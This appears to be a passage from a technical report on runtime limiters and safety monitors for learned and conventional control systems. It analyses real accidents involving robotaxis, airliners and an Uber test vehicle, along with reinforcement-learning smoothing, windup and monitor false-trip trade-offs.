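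Other operators have since adopted learned cooling controllers. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes one at sites of the Canadian telecommunications company TELUS, where cooling uses about 40% of the energy, and another that began controlling cooling in a 15,000 m² building in Northern Europe in 2020. Developers trained the second in a simulation of the building (a digital twin). The review also includes a deployment that used Lagrangian relaxation, a training method that adds an adjustable penalty when the controller breaks a limit. The penalty discourages violations during training but does not block commands once the controller is in service, so the building still needs a separate check.

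## How can a system become unsafe while every output stays within its limits?

A system can become dangerous even if a limiter stops every command that breaks a limit. Earlier examples include the car that coasts into an obstacle, the permitted insulin doses that add up to an overdose, and the simulated roll hardover on the NF-15B that never tripped the monitor. These failures arise in several ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

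| Failure | What goes wrong | Case | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | A normal command does not suit the situation | Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Yes, at least in predicting the pedestrian's path |
| Accumulation | Small commands add up | Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | No |
| Sequence | The order and timing of commands cause harm | American Airlines flight 587, 2001 | No, a human pilot |
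| Combination | Two commands are safe separately but not together | Calculated example of braking while steering | Not needed |
| Oscillation | Commands jump back and forth | Drone experiments, 2021 | Yes |
| Saturation | The limit changes how the controller behaves | Gripen fighter, 1993 | No, a human pilot and conventional software |
| Omission | No command comes when one is necessary | Cruise robotaxi's late braking | Yes, at least in predicting the pedestrian's path |

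### A normal command in the wrong situation

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

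After a collision, the car's software had it either pull over or stay where it was, depending on the type of collision. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) attributes the dragging of the pedestrian to the collision detection subsystem, which classified the impact as a side collision and commanded the car to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a stationary car blocks traffic. The classification was wrong, partly because the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors.

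No practical limit on speed, acceleration or steering would have blocked the manoeuvre, because a usable car must be able to travel at 7.7 mph. The car used machine learning to predict where pedestrians would go, but the recall report describes the collision detection subsystem only as software and does not specify whether any of it was learned.

The system had no check that the car had to pass before moving again. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests waiting for confirmation from remote staff after a crash with a pedestrian. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. A waiting car obstructs the road, however, and Cruise had already come into conflict with the city over cars that hindered emergency services. Cruise instead recalled all 950 affected systems to update the collision detection software,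 and stated that the new version would have kept the car stationary in this accident. When it filed the recall in November 2023, only its supervised test fleet had the update, and the driverless cars were to receive it before returning to service. A confirmation rule would also cover collisions that the new software still misclassifies.

A different check limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, and 3.8 seconds after the impact one wheel began to spin. The software detected that the car was not moving as expected and stopped it, though it never detected that someone was underneath. Without that stop, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

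### Small commands that accumulate

The Boeing 737 MAX had a flight-control program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which had no learned component. If a sensor showed a high angle of attack while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that sets pitch trim. One activation could move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation lasted just over nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on their control columns. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS activated again and could move the stabiliser up to another 2.5 degrees.

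Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (KNKT, 2019) found that the left angle-of-attack sensor read about 21 degrees too high and that MCAS relied on that sensor alone. The captain countered the MCAS activations about 20 times and kept the aircraft under control. After he handed over to the first officer, the corrections became shorter and no longer fully reversed each activation. By the end, the pilots would have had to pull on the column with more than 100 pounds of force to hold the nose up. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false angle-of-attack reading, killing 157 people.

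The limit failed because it applied to each activation separately, so errors could accumulate. For example, if each activation moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilot moves it back 1.5 degrees, the aircraft ends each cycle 1 degree further out of trim. After four cycles, it is 4 degrees further out of trim, although no activation exceeded its limit. According to KNKT, Boeing had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one because it assumed that the crew would fully correct each one before the next.

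A limit on accumulation has to count the total since the last safe condition and must not reset while the cause persists. Boeing's revised software, which the FAA approved in November 2020, allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes high. It also keeps the total movement small enough for the pilots to counter by pulling the column, and it doesn't activate if the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. The sensor comparison addresses the fault that set off both accidents, and the limits on repetition and total movement would also reduce the harm from a fault that affected both sensors.

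### A damaging sequence of commands

American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, crashed in New York on 12 November 2001 after its tail fin broke off in flight. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. A human pilot was flying, and the aircraft had no learned component. The following account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004).

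The aircraft on Flight 587 had a rudder travel limiter that allowed less rudder at higher airspeeds. The limit was 30 degrees in either direction at up to 165 knots, 9.3 degrees at 250 knots and 3.5 degrees at 395 knots or more. The aircraft was climbing at about 240 knots when it met turbulence from a Boeing 747 ahead. The first officer pressed the right rudder pedal, then the left, and kept alternating between them. The NTSB found no mechanical failure that could have moved the rudder.

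Reversing the rudder puts much more load on the fin than holding it to one side. Right rudder turns the nose to the right, so the air meets the fin from the left and pushes it to the right. If the pilot then applies left rudder before the aircraft straightens, the rudder also pushes the fin to the right, and the two forces add. The NTSB reconstructed the following angles for the period before the fin started to break.

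| Time before the fin broke | Rudder | Sideslip angle |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 s | 11° left | About 4° left |
| 1.6 s | 10.2° left | About 7° left |
| 0 s | 10° to 11° right | 11° to 12° right |

The rudder stayed at about the same deflection while the sideslip nearly tripled. A simplified calculation gives a similar pattern. Suppose full rudder held to one side produces a steady sideslip of 4 degrees, but the aircraft overshoots each new steady value by half the distance it has to swing. The first rudder input takes it to 6 degrees. If the pilot reverses the rudder at that moment, the aircraft has to swing 10 degrees to reach 4 degrees on the other side, and it overshoots to 9. Two more reversals, each made at the peak, take it to 10.5 and then 11.25 degrees.

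The fin broke under about twice the greatest load expected in service, and the design rules required it to withstand only 1.5 times that expected load. The first rudder input alone would not have broken it. The NTSB concluded that if the first officer had stopped making rudder inputs at any point before the break, the aircraft's natural stability would have brought the sideslip back to nearly zero.

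The limiter's design may have made the reversals easier. It reduced rudder travel by moving the pedal stops closer together, so full rudder took 4 inches of pedal movement and 65 pounds of force at 135 knots, but only 1.2 inches and 32 pounds at 250 knots. The first officer may therefore have thought he was using only part of the rudder's range. The NTSB also cited both his tendency to overreact to turbulence and a training exercise that exaggerated its effects. An American Airlines training manager testified that most pilots believed a limiter would protect the aircraft's structure.

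The limiter had a narrower purpose. The design rules assumed that a pilot would make one full input in one axis and then return to steady flight. They did not consider repeated inputs in one axis or full inputs in several axes at once. The safe rudder angle also depended on more than airspeed, because the load varied with the sideslip that earlier commands had produced.

One extra check could count full rudder reversals within a few seconds. Another could estimate the load from the current sideslip and reduce the permitted rudder in the direction that adds to that load. Some other aircraft have a physical version of this protection because their rudder actuators have limited force and cannot push the rudder further once the air pressure on it becomes too high. The A300-600 had a yaw damper, which makes small rudder movements to stop the aircraft swinging from side to side, but the first officer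 overrode it by pressing hard on the pedals at the limit. According to the NTSB's simulations, the damper would otherwise have reduced the sideslip, though not enough to stop it building up.

### Safe commands in an unsafe combination

A car's tyres have to provide grip for braking and steering at the same time. Suppose they can produce a total acceleration of 8 m/s² in any direction on a dry road, and a limiter allows up to 6 m/s² of braking and up to 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The car can do either safely. But the two accelerations act at right angles, so doing both at full strength requires

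√(6² + 6²) ≈ 8.5 m/s²

A network might brake hard while swerving around an obstacle. The braking and steering commands could each stay within their own limits but together require more grip than the tyres can provide, causing the car to skid.

The extra check is a joint limit:

√(braking² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ 8 m/s²

Full braking leaves 5.3 m/s² for steering. If the network outputs 6 m/s² for both braking and steering, the limiter can reduce both to about 5.7 m/s², which preserves the direction of the total force, or it can prioritize one of them.

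Instead of using a joint limit, engineers could lower both separate limits to 5.6 m/s². The car could then never brake at full strength, even on a straight road, and its stopping distance from 20 m/s would rise from 33.3 to 35.7 m. The joint limit removes only the dangerous combinations, but it depends on an estimate of the available grip. On a wet road with a grip of 5 m/s², both the joint limit and the lower separate limits would be too high.

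### Oscillation between permitted extremes

Reinforcement learning often produces controllers that switch rapidly between large commands in opposite directions. If the reward depends only on how closely the plant follows its target, it includes no penalty for straining the actuators. Many simulators also let actuators respond instantly and without wear, so rapid switching does not hurt performance during training. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained controllers that could choose only the two extremes of each actuator's range. On several standard simulated tasks, these controllers performed about as well as ones that could choose any value in the range.

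The earlier car monitor would miss some of this behaviour. It allows the acceleration to change by up to 2 m/s² per step, so a network could alternate between +1 and −1 m/s² twenty times a second without raising a flag. A limit based on recorded outputs would also miss this oscillation if the network was already oscillating during the recording.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2021) addressed the problem during training in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*. Their method adds two penalties to the training objective:

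objective = reward − λ₁‖π(s) − π(s_next)‖ − λ₂‖π(s) − π(s_near)‖

Here π(s) is the command the network gives in state s. The first penalty discourages large changes in the command from one step to the next. The second discourages large differences between the commands for s and a randomly chosen nearby state, so that a little sensor noise does not change the command much. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. On a real four-rotor drone, the smoother controllers used almost 80% less power.

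Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared later methods in *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*. Some methods penalise abrupt changes during training, while others restrict the network's structure so that similar inputs must give similar outputs. The best method combined both approaches. It made the commands 26.8% smoother than those of the unmodified controllers and reduced performance by at most 2.8%. The tests included simulations and real walking robots.

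Training penalties make oscillation less likely but do not prevent it in states the training did not cover. A run-time monitor can count the command's reversals within a sliding time window and trip when the count exceeds a set limit. It should ignore very small reversals, which sensor noise causes even when the controller is working properly. Alternatively, engineers can smooth the output with a filter, but filters add delay. At 20 commands per second, sending the average of the last five delays the response by about 0.1 seconds.

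### When the limit changes the controller's behaviour

A controller is saturated when its command exceeds what the limiter allows or the actuator can deliver. The plant then receives a permitted command, but the controller no longer has the effect its designers expected.

One consequence is windup, which occurs in controllers that add up past errors. Suppose a car's speed controller uses

command = 0.5 × error + 0.1 × sum of past errors

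where the error is the target speed minus the actual speed, and the sum grows each second by the current error. The limiter clamps the command to between −6 and +2 m/s². The target is 20 m/s, but the car is on a hill so steep that it can only hold 15 m/s at the upper limit. After 20 seconds, the sum contributes 0.1 × 5 × 20 = 10 m/s² to the command, although the limiter still sends +2.

At the top of the hill, the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and reaches its target speed in 2.5 seconds. It should then stop accelerating, but the accumulated sum keeps the command above the limit. The limiter correctly caps the acceleration at 2 m/s² throughout, but the car keeps accelerating for another 5.5 seconds and reaches about 31 m/s before the command falls below +2.

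The usual remedy is to stop adding to the sum while the command is at its limit and the error would push it further. In this example, the sum then stays at zero while the car climbs at 15 m/s, and the command starts to fall at 16 m/s, well before the car reaches its target. The sum grows only after that, so the overshoot is small. The NF-15B's floating limiter applied the same principle by stopping the networks' learning while it clamped their commands. A network that receives accumulated error as an input, or stores information from earlier steps, can wind up in a similar way. Engineers can reduce this risk by giving the network the command the limiter actually sent.

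Rate limits instead delay large movements. Suppose a controller moves a control surface back and forth in a smooth wave, once every two seconds, and the surface can move at most 10 degrees per second.

| Commanded swing | Fastest commanded movement | Actual swing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±3° | 9.4°/s | ±3° | None |
| ±10° | 31.4°/s | ±5° | 0.33 s |
| ±20° | 62.8°/s | ±5° | 0.42 s |

In the second row, the surface can cover only 10 degrees in each one-second half-cycle, so it swings between −5 and +5. It keeps moving up until it meets the command, which by then has passed its peak of 10 degrees and fallen back to 5. This happens a sixth of a cycle after the peak. When the limiter is saturated throughout the cycle, the delay as an angle is

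delay = arccos(actual swing ÷ commanded swing)

which gives 60 degrees, where a full cycle is 360.

The delay is dangerous because a pilot or controller that gets no response tends to command a larger movement, which increases the delay. In the most severe test with its networks on, the NF-15B had a phase margin of 46 degrees, so an extra lag of 60 degrees at the critical frequency would have exceeded it. The surface also moves less than commanded, which weakens the control loop. The weaker loop may partly compensate for the delay in a naturally stable aircraft, but an aircraft that needs continuous control to stay stable may become uncontrollable.

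A Saab Gripen fighter crashed during an air display in Stockholm in August 1993. Large, rapid stick movements had driven its control surfaces to their maximum speed, causing a pilot-induced oscillation like those in the NF-15B tests. The Gripen was naturally unstable and relied on conventional flight control software. In a 1997 report cited by the NTSB, the US National Research Council advised that even extreme manoeuvres and severe turbulence should not drive actuators to their limits.

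If engineers cannot provide faster actuators, they can use a rate limiter that reverses as soon as the command does, instead of waiting for the surface to catch up. This removes most of the delay, but the commanded and actual positions temporarily differ. A monitor can also measure what share of the last few seconds the command has spent at a limit. Commands normally saturate briefly, but if they stay saturated, the controller is no longer fully in control.

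### A missing command

A limiter can change an excessive command but cannot supply a necessary command that the network fails to give. Checking the age of the latest output detects a network that has stopped sending outputs, but not one that keeps sending "continue" when it should brake.

The Cruise robotaxi also failed in this way before the impact. The pedestrian crossed its lane 5 seconds before the impact, and the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in front of it because a learned component predicted that she would be out of the way in time. The acceleration averaged 1.4 m/s², below openpilot's limit of 2 m/s². She then stopped in the next lane. The car's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for one.

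The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and she re-entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. According to the investigation that Koopman cites, the robotaxi would have avoided her if it had begun to brake when she re-entered the lane. It sent its first braking command 0.53 seconds later.

The software issued that braking command because the car's sensors showed something in the road ahead that might be a person, even though its tracking of the pedestrian had become intermittent. This kind of check can catch an omission because it uses simple measurements to calculate the minimum response the situation requires, and acts if the main controller provides less. The state-dependent limit for the car approaching an obstacle does the same by requiring a minimum level of braking at each distance.

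The check must act early enough to leave time for braking. An earlier trigger could have slowed the robotaxi in response to the collision in the next lane, before anything entered the robotaxi's path. But people often stand close to moving traffic, so a car that braked for every possible collision nearby would brake often and risk being hit from behind.

### Monitoring commands over time and in context

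Most of the extra checks in these cases use information that a limit on a single command does not, such as earlier commands, other commands sent at the same time, or the state of the plant and its surroundings. Engineers can write many of these checks as simple rules, but only for failures they have thought of. A more general monitor predicts whether the whole system will become unsafe.

Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, point out that a wrong output is not always dangerous. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck can still keep a safe distance from it. Their monitor therefore doesn't judge whether the network is right. It forecasts a safety metric, a number that shows how close the system is to breaking a safety requirement. For an aircraft that must taxi within 5 m of the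 runway's centre line, the metric is

y = |distance from the centre line| − 5 m

The system breaks the requirement when y reaches zero. The monitor predicts y for the next few seconds from recent values of y, recent outputs of the learned component, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. It doesn't need the component's training data or internal values, which a supplier may not disclose.

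The monitor predicts a range of possible values of y with their probabilities, and engineers choose how cautiously to act on that forecast. Suppose the median forecast puts the aircraft 4.2 m from the centre line in three seconds, with a 5% chance that it will be at least 5 m away. The monitor trips if it uses the 95% quantile but not if it uses the median.

Sharifi and colleagues tested four types of forecasting network on simulations of a taxiing aircraft and a car keeping its lane, and found the approach effective in both. A network called the Temporal Fusion Transformer was the most accurate at predicting imminent violations, those no further ahead than the minimum time needed to react. Its speed and memory use were acceptable for an onboard computer. The monitor needs a reliable measurement of the safety metric. Satellite positioning measures the aircraft's distance from the centre line,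 so an error there could make the monitor's predictions wrong even if the camera network was working well.

A more cautious monitor produces more false trips. In the example, if the forecast probabilities are accurate, 95% of trips at exactly that threshold are false, because the aircraft would have stayed within 5 m. Waiting until the median forecast reaches 5 m would lower that share to 50%, but the monitor would miss many real violations.

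A monitor's score can hide this cost. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, evaluates the monitors with a measure called F3, among others. It combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of violations that the monitor catches:

F3 = 10PR ÷ (9P + R)

The measure gives much more weight to recall than to precision, since a missed violation is usually worse than a false alarm. A monitor that catches 90% of violations and is right in 90% of its alarms scores 0.90, as does one that catches 99% but is right in only half of its alarms. The second may be safer in theory, but operators may not accept so many unnecessary trips.

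False trips also make up a larger share of all trips when violations are rarer in operation than in testing. Suppose one minute in every 10,000 comes just before a violation. A monitor that catches 99% of violations and trips falsely in 0.1% of safe minutes would produce about ten false trips for every real one.

Engineers can improve the monitor by finding which outputs are dangerous in which conditions. Sharifi's thesis describes a search method that does this in a driving simulator. It develops a set of operating conditions and a set of possible component outputs, then tests them together to find the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations. The boundary is probabilistic because the same combination can lead to different results, for example when a simulated pedestrian takes a different path. The method found more distinct points near the boundary than a standard genetic algorithm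 did, but each test still required a computationally intensive simulation.

A forecasting monitor is a learned component, so it has the same verification problem as the neural input monitors described earlier. Simple rules are easier to verify, but each one adds false trips. If engineers add seven independent checks and each trips falsely once every 1,000 hours, the system trips falsely about once every 143 hours.

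## When does the protection itself cause harm?

Each added check gives the protection another way to act when it should not, and the response itself can be dangerous. A system that pushes an aircraft's nose down to prevent a stall can also do so in normal flight.

### A false reading on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight computers abruptly lowered the nose. The movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 seriously. The software had no learned component. The following account comes from *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

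The A330 has two functions that lower the nose at a high angle of attack. One prevents a stall, and the other counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed. Both used the same measured angle, which the computers obtained from three sensors, each with its own data unit. Two minutes before the upset, unit 1 began to send brief false values, some as high as 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2.3 degrees.

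The computers compared the three angles 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a threshold for over a second, they rejected the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. For control, they normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2 and limited how fast that average could change. If either sensor's reading deviated from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.

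Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value during a manoeuvre, so the computers needed a fresh one after that time. For that one sample, they averaged sensors 1 and 2 without comparing them with sensor 3 or limiting the change. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with two spikes.

| Time since the first spike began | Data from unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
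|---|---|---|
| 0 s | False spike | 2.3°, held |
| Before 1 s | Correct again | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | Second spike, 50.6° | 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Correct again | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the second was present just as the hold ended. The limit on the rate of change, which normally blocks spikes, then slowed the return to the true angle. Together, the two functions moved the elevators by 10 degrees, and for about 1.8 seconds the captain's stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. A weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

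If the computers had used the median for control, the value would have stayed at 2.3 degrees. Airbus chose the average because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. During a test flight in December 1991, an earlier version of the software rejected sensor 1 when it was the only correct one. Airbus redesigned the software to prevent this and added the 1.2-second hold, which introduced the new fault.

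Airbus had considered a false nose-down command in its safety assessment, but the only cause it identified was two data units failing at once, which it put at less than one in a billion per flight hour. The data unit's manufacturer had not listed repeated spikes as a possible failure. Testing was also unlikely to reveal the problem, since this was the only such upset in more than 28 million flight hours. The ATSB advises designers to examine how different input values affect each mode of operation, particularly during transitions between modes.

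The investigators list simpler checks that could have helped, including a range check on each measured angle, a limit on how fast each angle may change, and a comparison with the aircraft's pitch. An angle of attack of 50 degrees is implausible for an airliner in level cruise, so an extreme-value monitor on the input could have flagged the spikes. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

### Sensors shared by controller and monitor

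Much of the A330's extensive redundancy protected against faulty computers rather than faulty data. Each of the three primary computers had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. Both channels received the same spikes and followed the same specification. They disagreed only because they sampled the data at slightly different times. This disagreement removed the first computer from control of the elevators, but only after the pitch-down had started. A second computer took over, received the same data and commanded the second pitch-down.

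Comparing several sensors also fails when most of them are wrong. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321 that also had conventional software, was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position at about 4.5 degrees. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, all three sensors had worked normally at take-off, and the two froze about eight minutes later at an outside temperature of −35 °C.

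The stall protection's threshold falls as the Mach number rises. By Mach 0.675, it had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen readings. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection activated and lowered the nose. He pulled the stick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft still reached a descent rate of 4,000 feet per minute. The commander took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet lower. About a minute after the protection activated, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that was not frozen, because its readings differed from those of the other two.

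A range check with fixed limits would not have detected this fault, because 4.5 degrees is within the protection's limits at lower Mach numbers. A check for constant readings might have detected it, because both sensors had been frozen for more than six minutes. But a working sensor's reading may change very little in smooth flight, so the check would need a small tolerance and a long time window. A later US rule, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors on this family of aircraft.

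Blocked sensors can also hide a real danger. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an Airbus A320 that stalled during low-speed checks near Perpignan, France, in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The crew did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors, and a protection that relies on blocked sensors cannot respond when the angle of attack rises.

A shared sensor can cancel much of the benefit of a separate monitor, as in the MCAS accidents, where the software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Suppose a network gives a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and its monitor misses one such command in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million hours. If a shared sensor also causes both to fail together once in a million hours, the total rate is 11 times as high, and improving the monitor's logic would barely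 reduce it.

State-dependent limits can prevent more accidents than a fixed clamp on the command, but they need measurements of the state, so a sensor fault can make them act wrongly. A fixed clamp avoids this problem because it doesn't use any sensors. For state-dependent limits, engineers can reduce this risk by giving the limiter its own sensors, preferably of a different kind, or by comparing each measurement with other quantities that should agree with it.

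### Limits on braking in Tempe

A limiter can also cause harm when its data are correct, if it blocks the action that would prevent an accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using to test its own automated driving system killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Such systems commonly use neural networks to recognise objects, but Uber's engineers had set the braking limits themselves.

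The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the braking limits in Uber's automated driving system. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by at most 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required more than this, the system suppressed braking for one second while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

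After the delay, the system braked up to its limits if that could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as possible just to reduce the speed of an unavoidable impact.

In Tempe, the sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It switched her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding the record of her earlier movement each time, so it could not predict her path correctly. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. The car, already slowing for a planned turn, hit her at 39 mph.

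The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the restrictions mattered. When the system detected the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), about 22.3 m from the point of impact.

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Increasing by 5 m/s² per second | About 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | About 17 mph |
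| 9 m/s² immediately | Stops about 1.6 m short |

The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. Brakes take a fraction of a second to build up force, so the last two rows are optimistic. Removing only the one-second delay would have made little difference, because braking would have reached just 6 m/s² by the collision. Without the limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact could have been much less severe.

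Even with the limits, the car could have stopped if the software had predicted the pedestrian's path earlier. With both limits in force, the car needed about 42 m to stop, so it had to begin braking a little over two seconds before the collision. The limits therefore left almost no protection if the software recognized a hazard late.

Uber relied on the human operator to prevent a crash, but the system did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. It alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

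Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, since sudden hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. However, the system could have braked moderately and alerted the operator while it verified the hazard. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second reduces a car's speed by about 7 mph, which is a minor disruption if the alarm is false. After the accident, Uber changed the system to brake up to its permitted maximum even when braking could no longer prevent a collision.

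### Should people be able to override a limit?

The main argument for letting people override a limiter is that they may have information it lacks. The captain of Qantas 72 could tell that his own display was unreliable because the standby instruments and the other pilot's display were steady. On 27 December 2008, another Qantas A330 had the same kind of data fault. Airbus had issued a procedure for it by then, and the crew switched off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds, which removed the risk of a false pitch-down.

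An override is less useful if the crew cannot tell what to switch off. The Qantas 72 crew received no message to disconnect the faulty unit. On the Lufthansa flight, switching off the third data unit had no effect because the computers had already rejected it. The commander had to keep the stick more than halfway back for nearly an hour. Technicians on the ground then worked out from transmitted data that the other two sensors might be frozen. The crew switched off one of the other two data units, which forced the computers into a mode without the stall protection.

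In December 2014, Airbus told crews to switch off two of the three data units if a fault again caused the protection to force the aircraft into a descent, because pulling the stick fully back might not stop it. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day. This let crews disable the protection, but they had to recognise the fault first.

The argument against letting pilots override a limiter is that limiters exist because people make mistakes, often without noticing. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, a report by the French air accident investigators (BEA), describes an Air France A321 that lost speed while approaching Paris in July 2012. The crew did not notice the loss of speed until the stall protection activated. The flight ended without damage. A pilot who believes the speed is normal might override a correct intervention.

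People also have little time to judge whether an intervention is correct. The Qantas captain pulled back as soon as the nose dropped, before he could have known the cause. A force-based override like the Boeing 777's might have let him shorten the pitch-down, but the ATSB points out that pulling too hard would have caused more severe accelerations during the recovery.

An override makes most sense when a trained person has independent instruments and enough time to use them. It offers little protection in a two-second emergency or when the person is not paying attention, as in the Tempe crash. In a cockpit, a force-based override is a reasonable compromise because it prevents accidental exceedances without requiring the crew to diagnose the fault.

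A learned component should not be able to override its own limiter, because the limiter exists to contain that component's errors. In a vehicle without a crew, a separate monitor could instead reduce the limiter's authority when the limiter's measurements disagree. The A330's computers eventually did this after repeated faults by switching to a mode without one of the two nose-lowering functions.

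### Networks trained behind a limiter

A limiter can also change what a network learns. If the limiter clamps commands during reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the command the plant receives rather than the network's original command.

For example, suppose the car's limiter allows accelerations from −6 to +2 m/s², the best acceleration in a certain state is +1, and the network outputs +5. The learning program tries nearby outputs, such as 4.5 and 5.5, but the limiter changes all of them to +2. They earn the same reward, so the program cannot tell which is better. With u for the network's output and c(u) for the clamped command, the effect of a small change is

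change in reward ≈ (slope of the reward) × (slope of c) × (change in u)

Outside the limits, the slope of c is zero, so the learning signal disappears. The network may keep giving excessive commands because it is never trained on their consequences.

A limiter can also cause harm by making the training data misleading. If it reduces an output of +30 to +2 but the record pairs +30 with the result of accelerating at +2, the network learns that +30 is harmless. Recording +2 avoids this error, but some learning algorithms assume that every recorded command came from the network, and they can make incorrect updates when one came from the limiter.

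A filter that depends on the plant's state, such as a control barrier function, can have a larger effect. If the filter always brakes in time, a network that accelerates towards every obstacle never collides in training and may even earn a high reward for arriving quickly. The two may work well together, but the network has not learned to brake, so it would be dangerous if the filter failed or used a wrong distance measurement.

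Training without the filter and adding it afterwards avoids this dependence, but the network does not learn how the plant responds when the filter intervenes. Unsafe commands also reach the plant during training, which is acceptable only in simulation.

Penalising interventions, as Phan and colleagues did when they retrained their simulated rover's network, restores the missing learning signal. A simple version is

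training objective = reward − k × |u − c(u)|

In the car example, an output of +5 receives a penalty of 3k, where the constant k sets the penalty's strength. Lowering the output to +4 reduces the penalty by k, so the network learns to return to the permitted range. If k is too large, the network may stay far inside the limits, because the random variations used in training would otherwise take it across them. The network also learns the wrong behaviour from a penalty if the limiter intervenes unnecessarily.

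If a component keeps learning in service, engineers can stop it from adapting while the limiter is changing its commands, as on the NF-15B. But then the component also can't learn to correct a real problem at the limit, so a long period of limiting should trigger a trip or an alert.

Developers can test whether a network depends on its filter by running it in simulation without the filter and counting the unsafe commands, as Phan and colleagues did. In service, they can record how often the filter intervenes and by how much. If interventions become more frequent, the network may have met unfamiliar conditions or become worse, even if the plant has stayed within its limits.

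### How people respond to false trips

Frequent false trips give people a reason to widen a limit or switch off the monitor. In the earlier example of a monitor with about ten false trips for every real one, the first five trips have a 62% chance of all being false. An operator who disables the monitor after those five trips may never have seen it prevent an accident.

Developers can remove protection because of the problems it might cause, as Uber did with its test vehicle. The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber deactivated while its own system was driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, as quoted by the trade publication Automotive Fleet, the reason was to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". Uber did not fully replace these functions, and the NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of protection and increased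 the risk of testing on public roads.

False warnings can also make people stop using equipment that works. The crew of Qantas 72 received repeated stall and overspeed warnings that they could not silence, although the aircraft was not close to either condition. The captain flew by hand for the rest of the flight, even though the second autopilot would have worked except during the pitch-downs. The investigators considered his choice understandable because he had little reason to trust the aircraft's systems and could respond faster to another pitch-down if he was already flying by hand.

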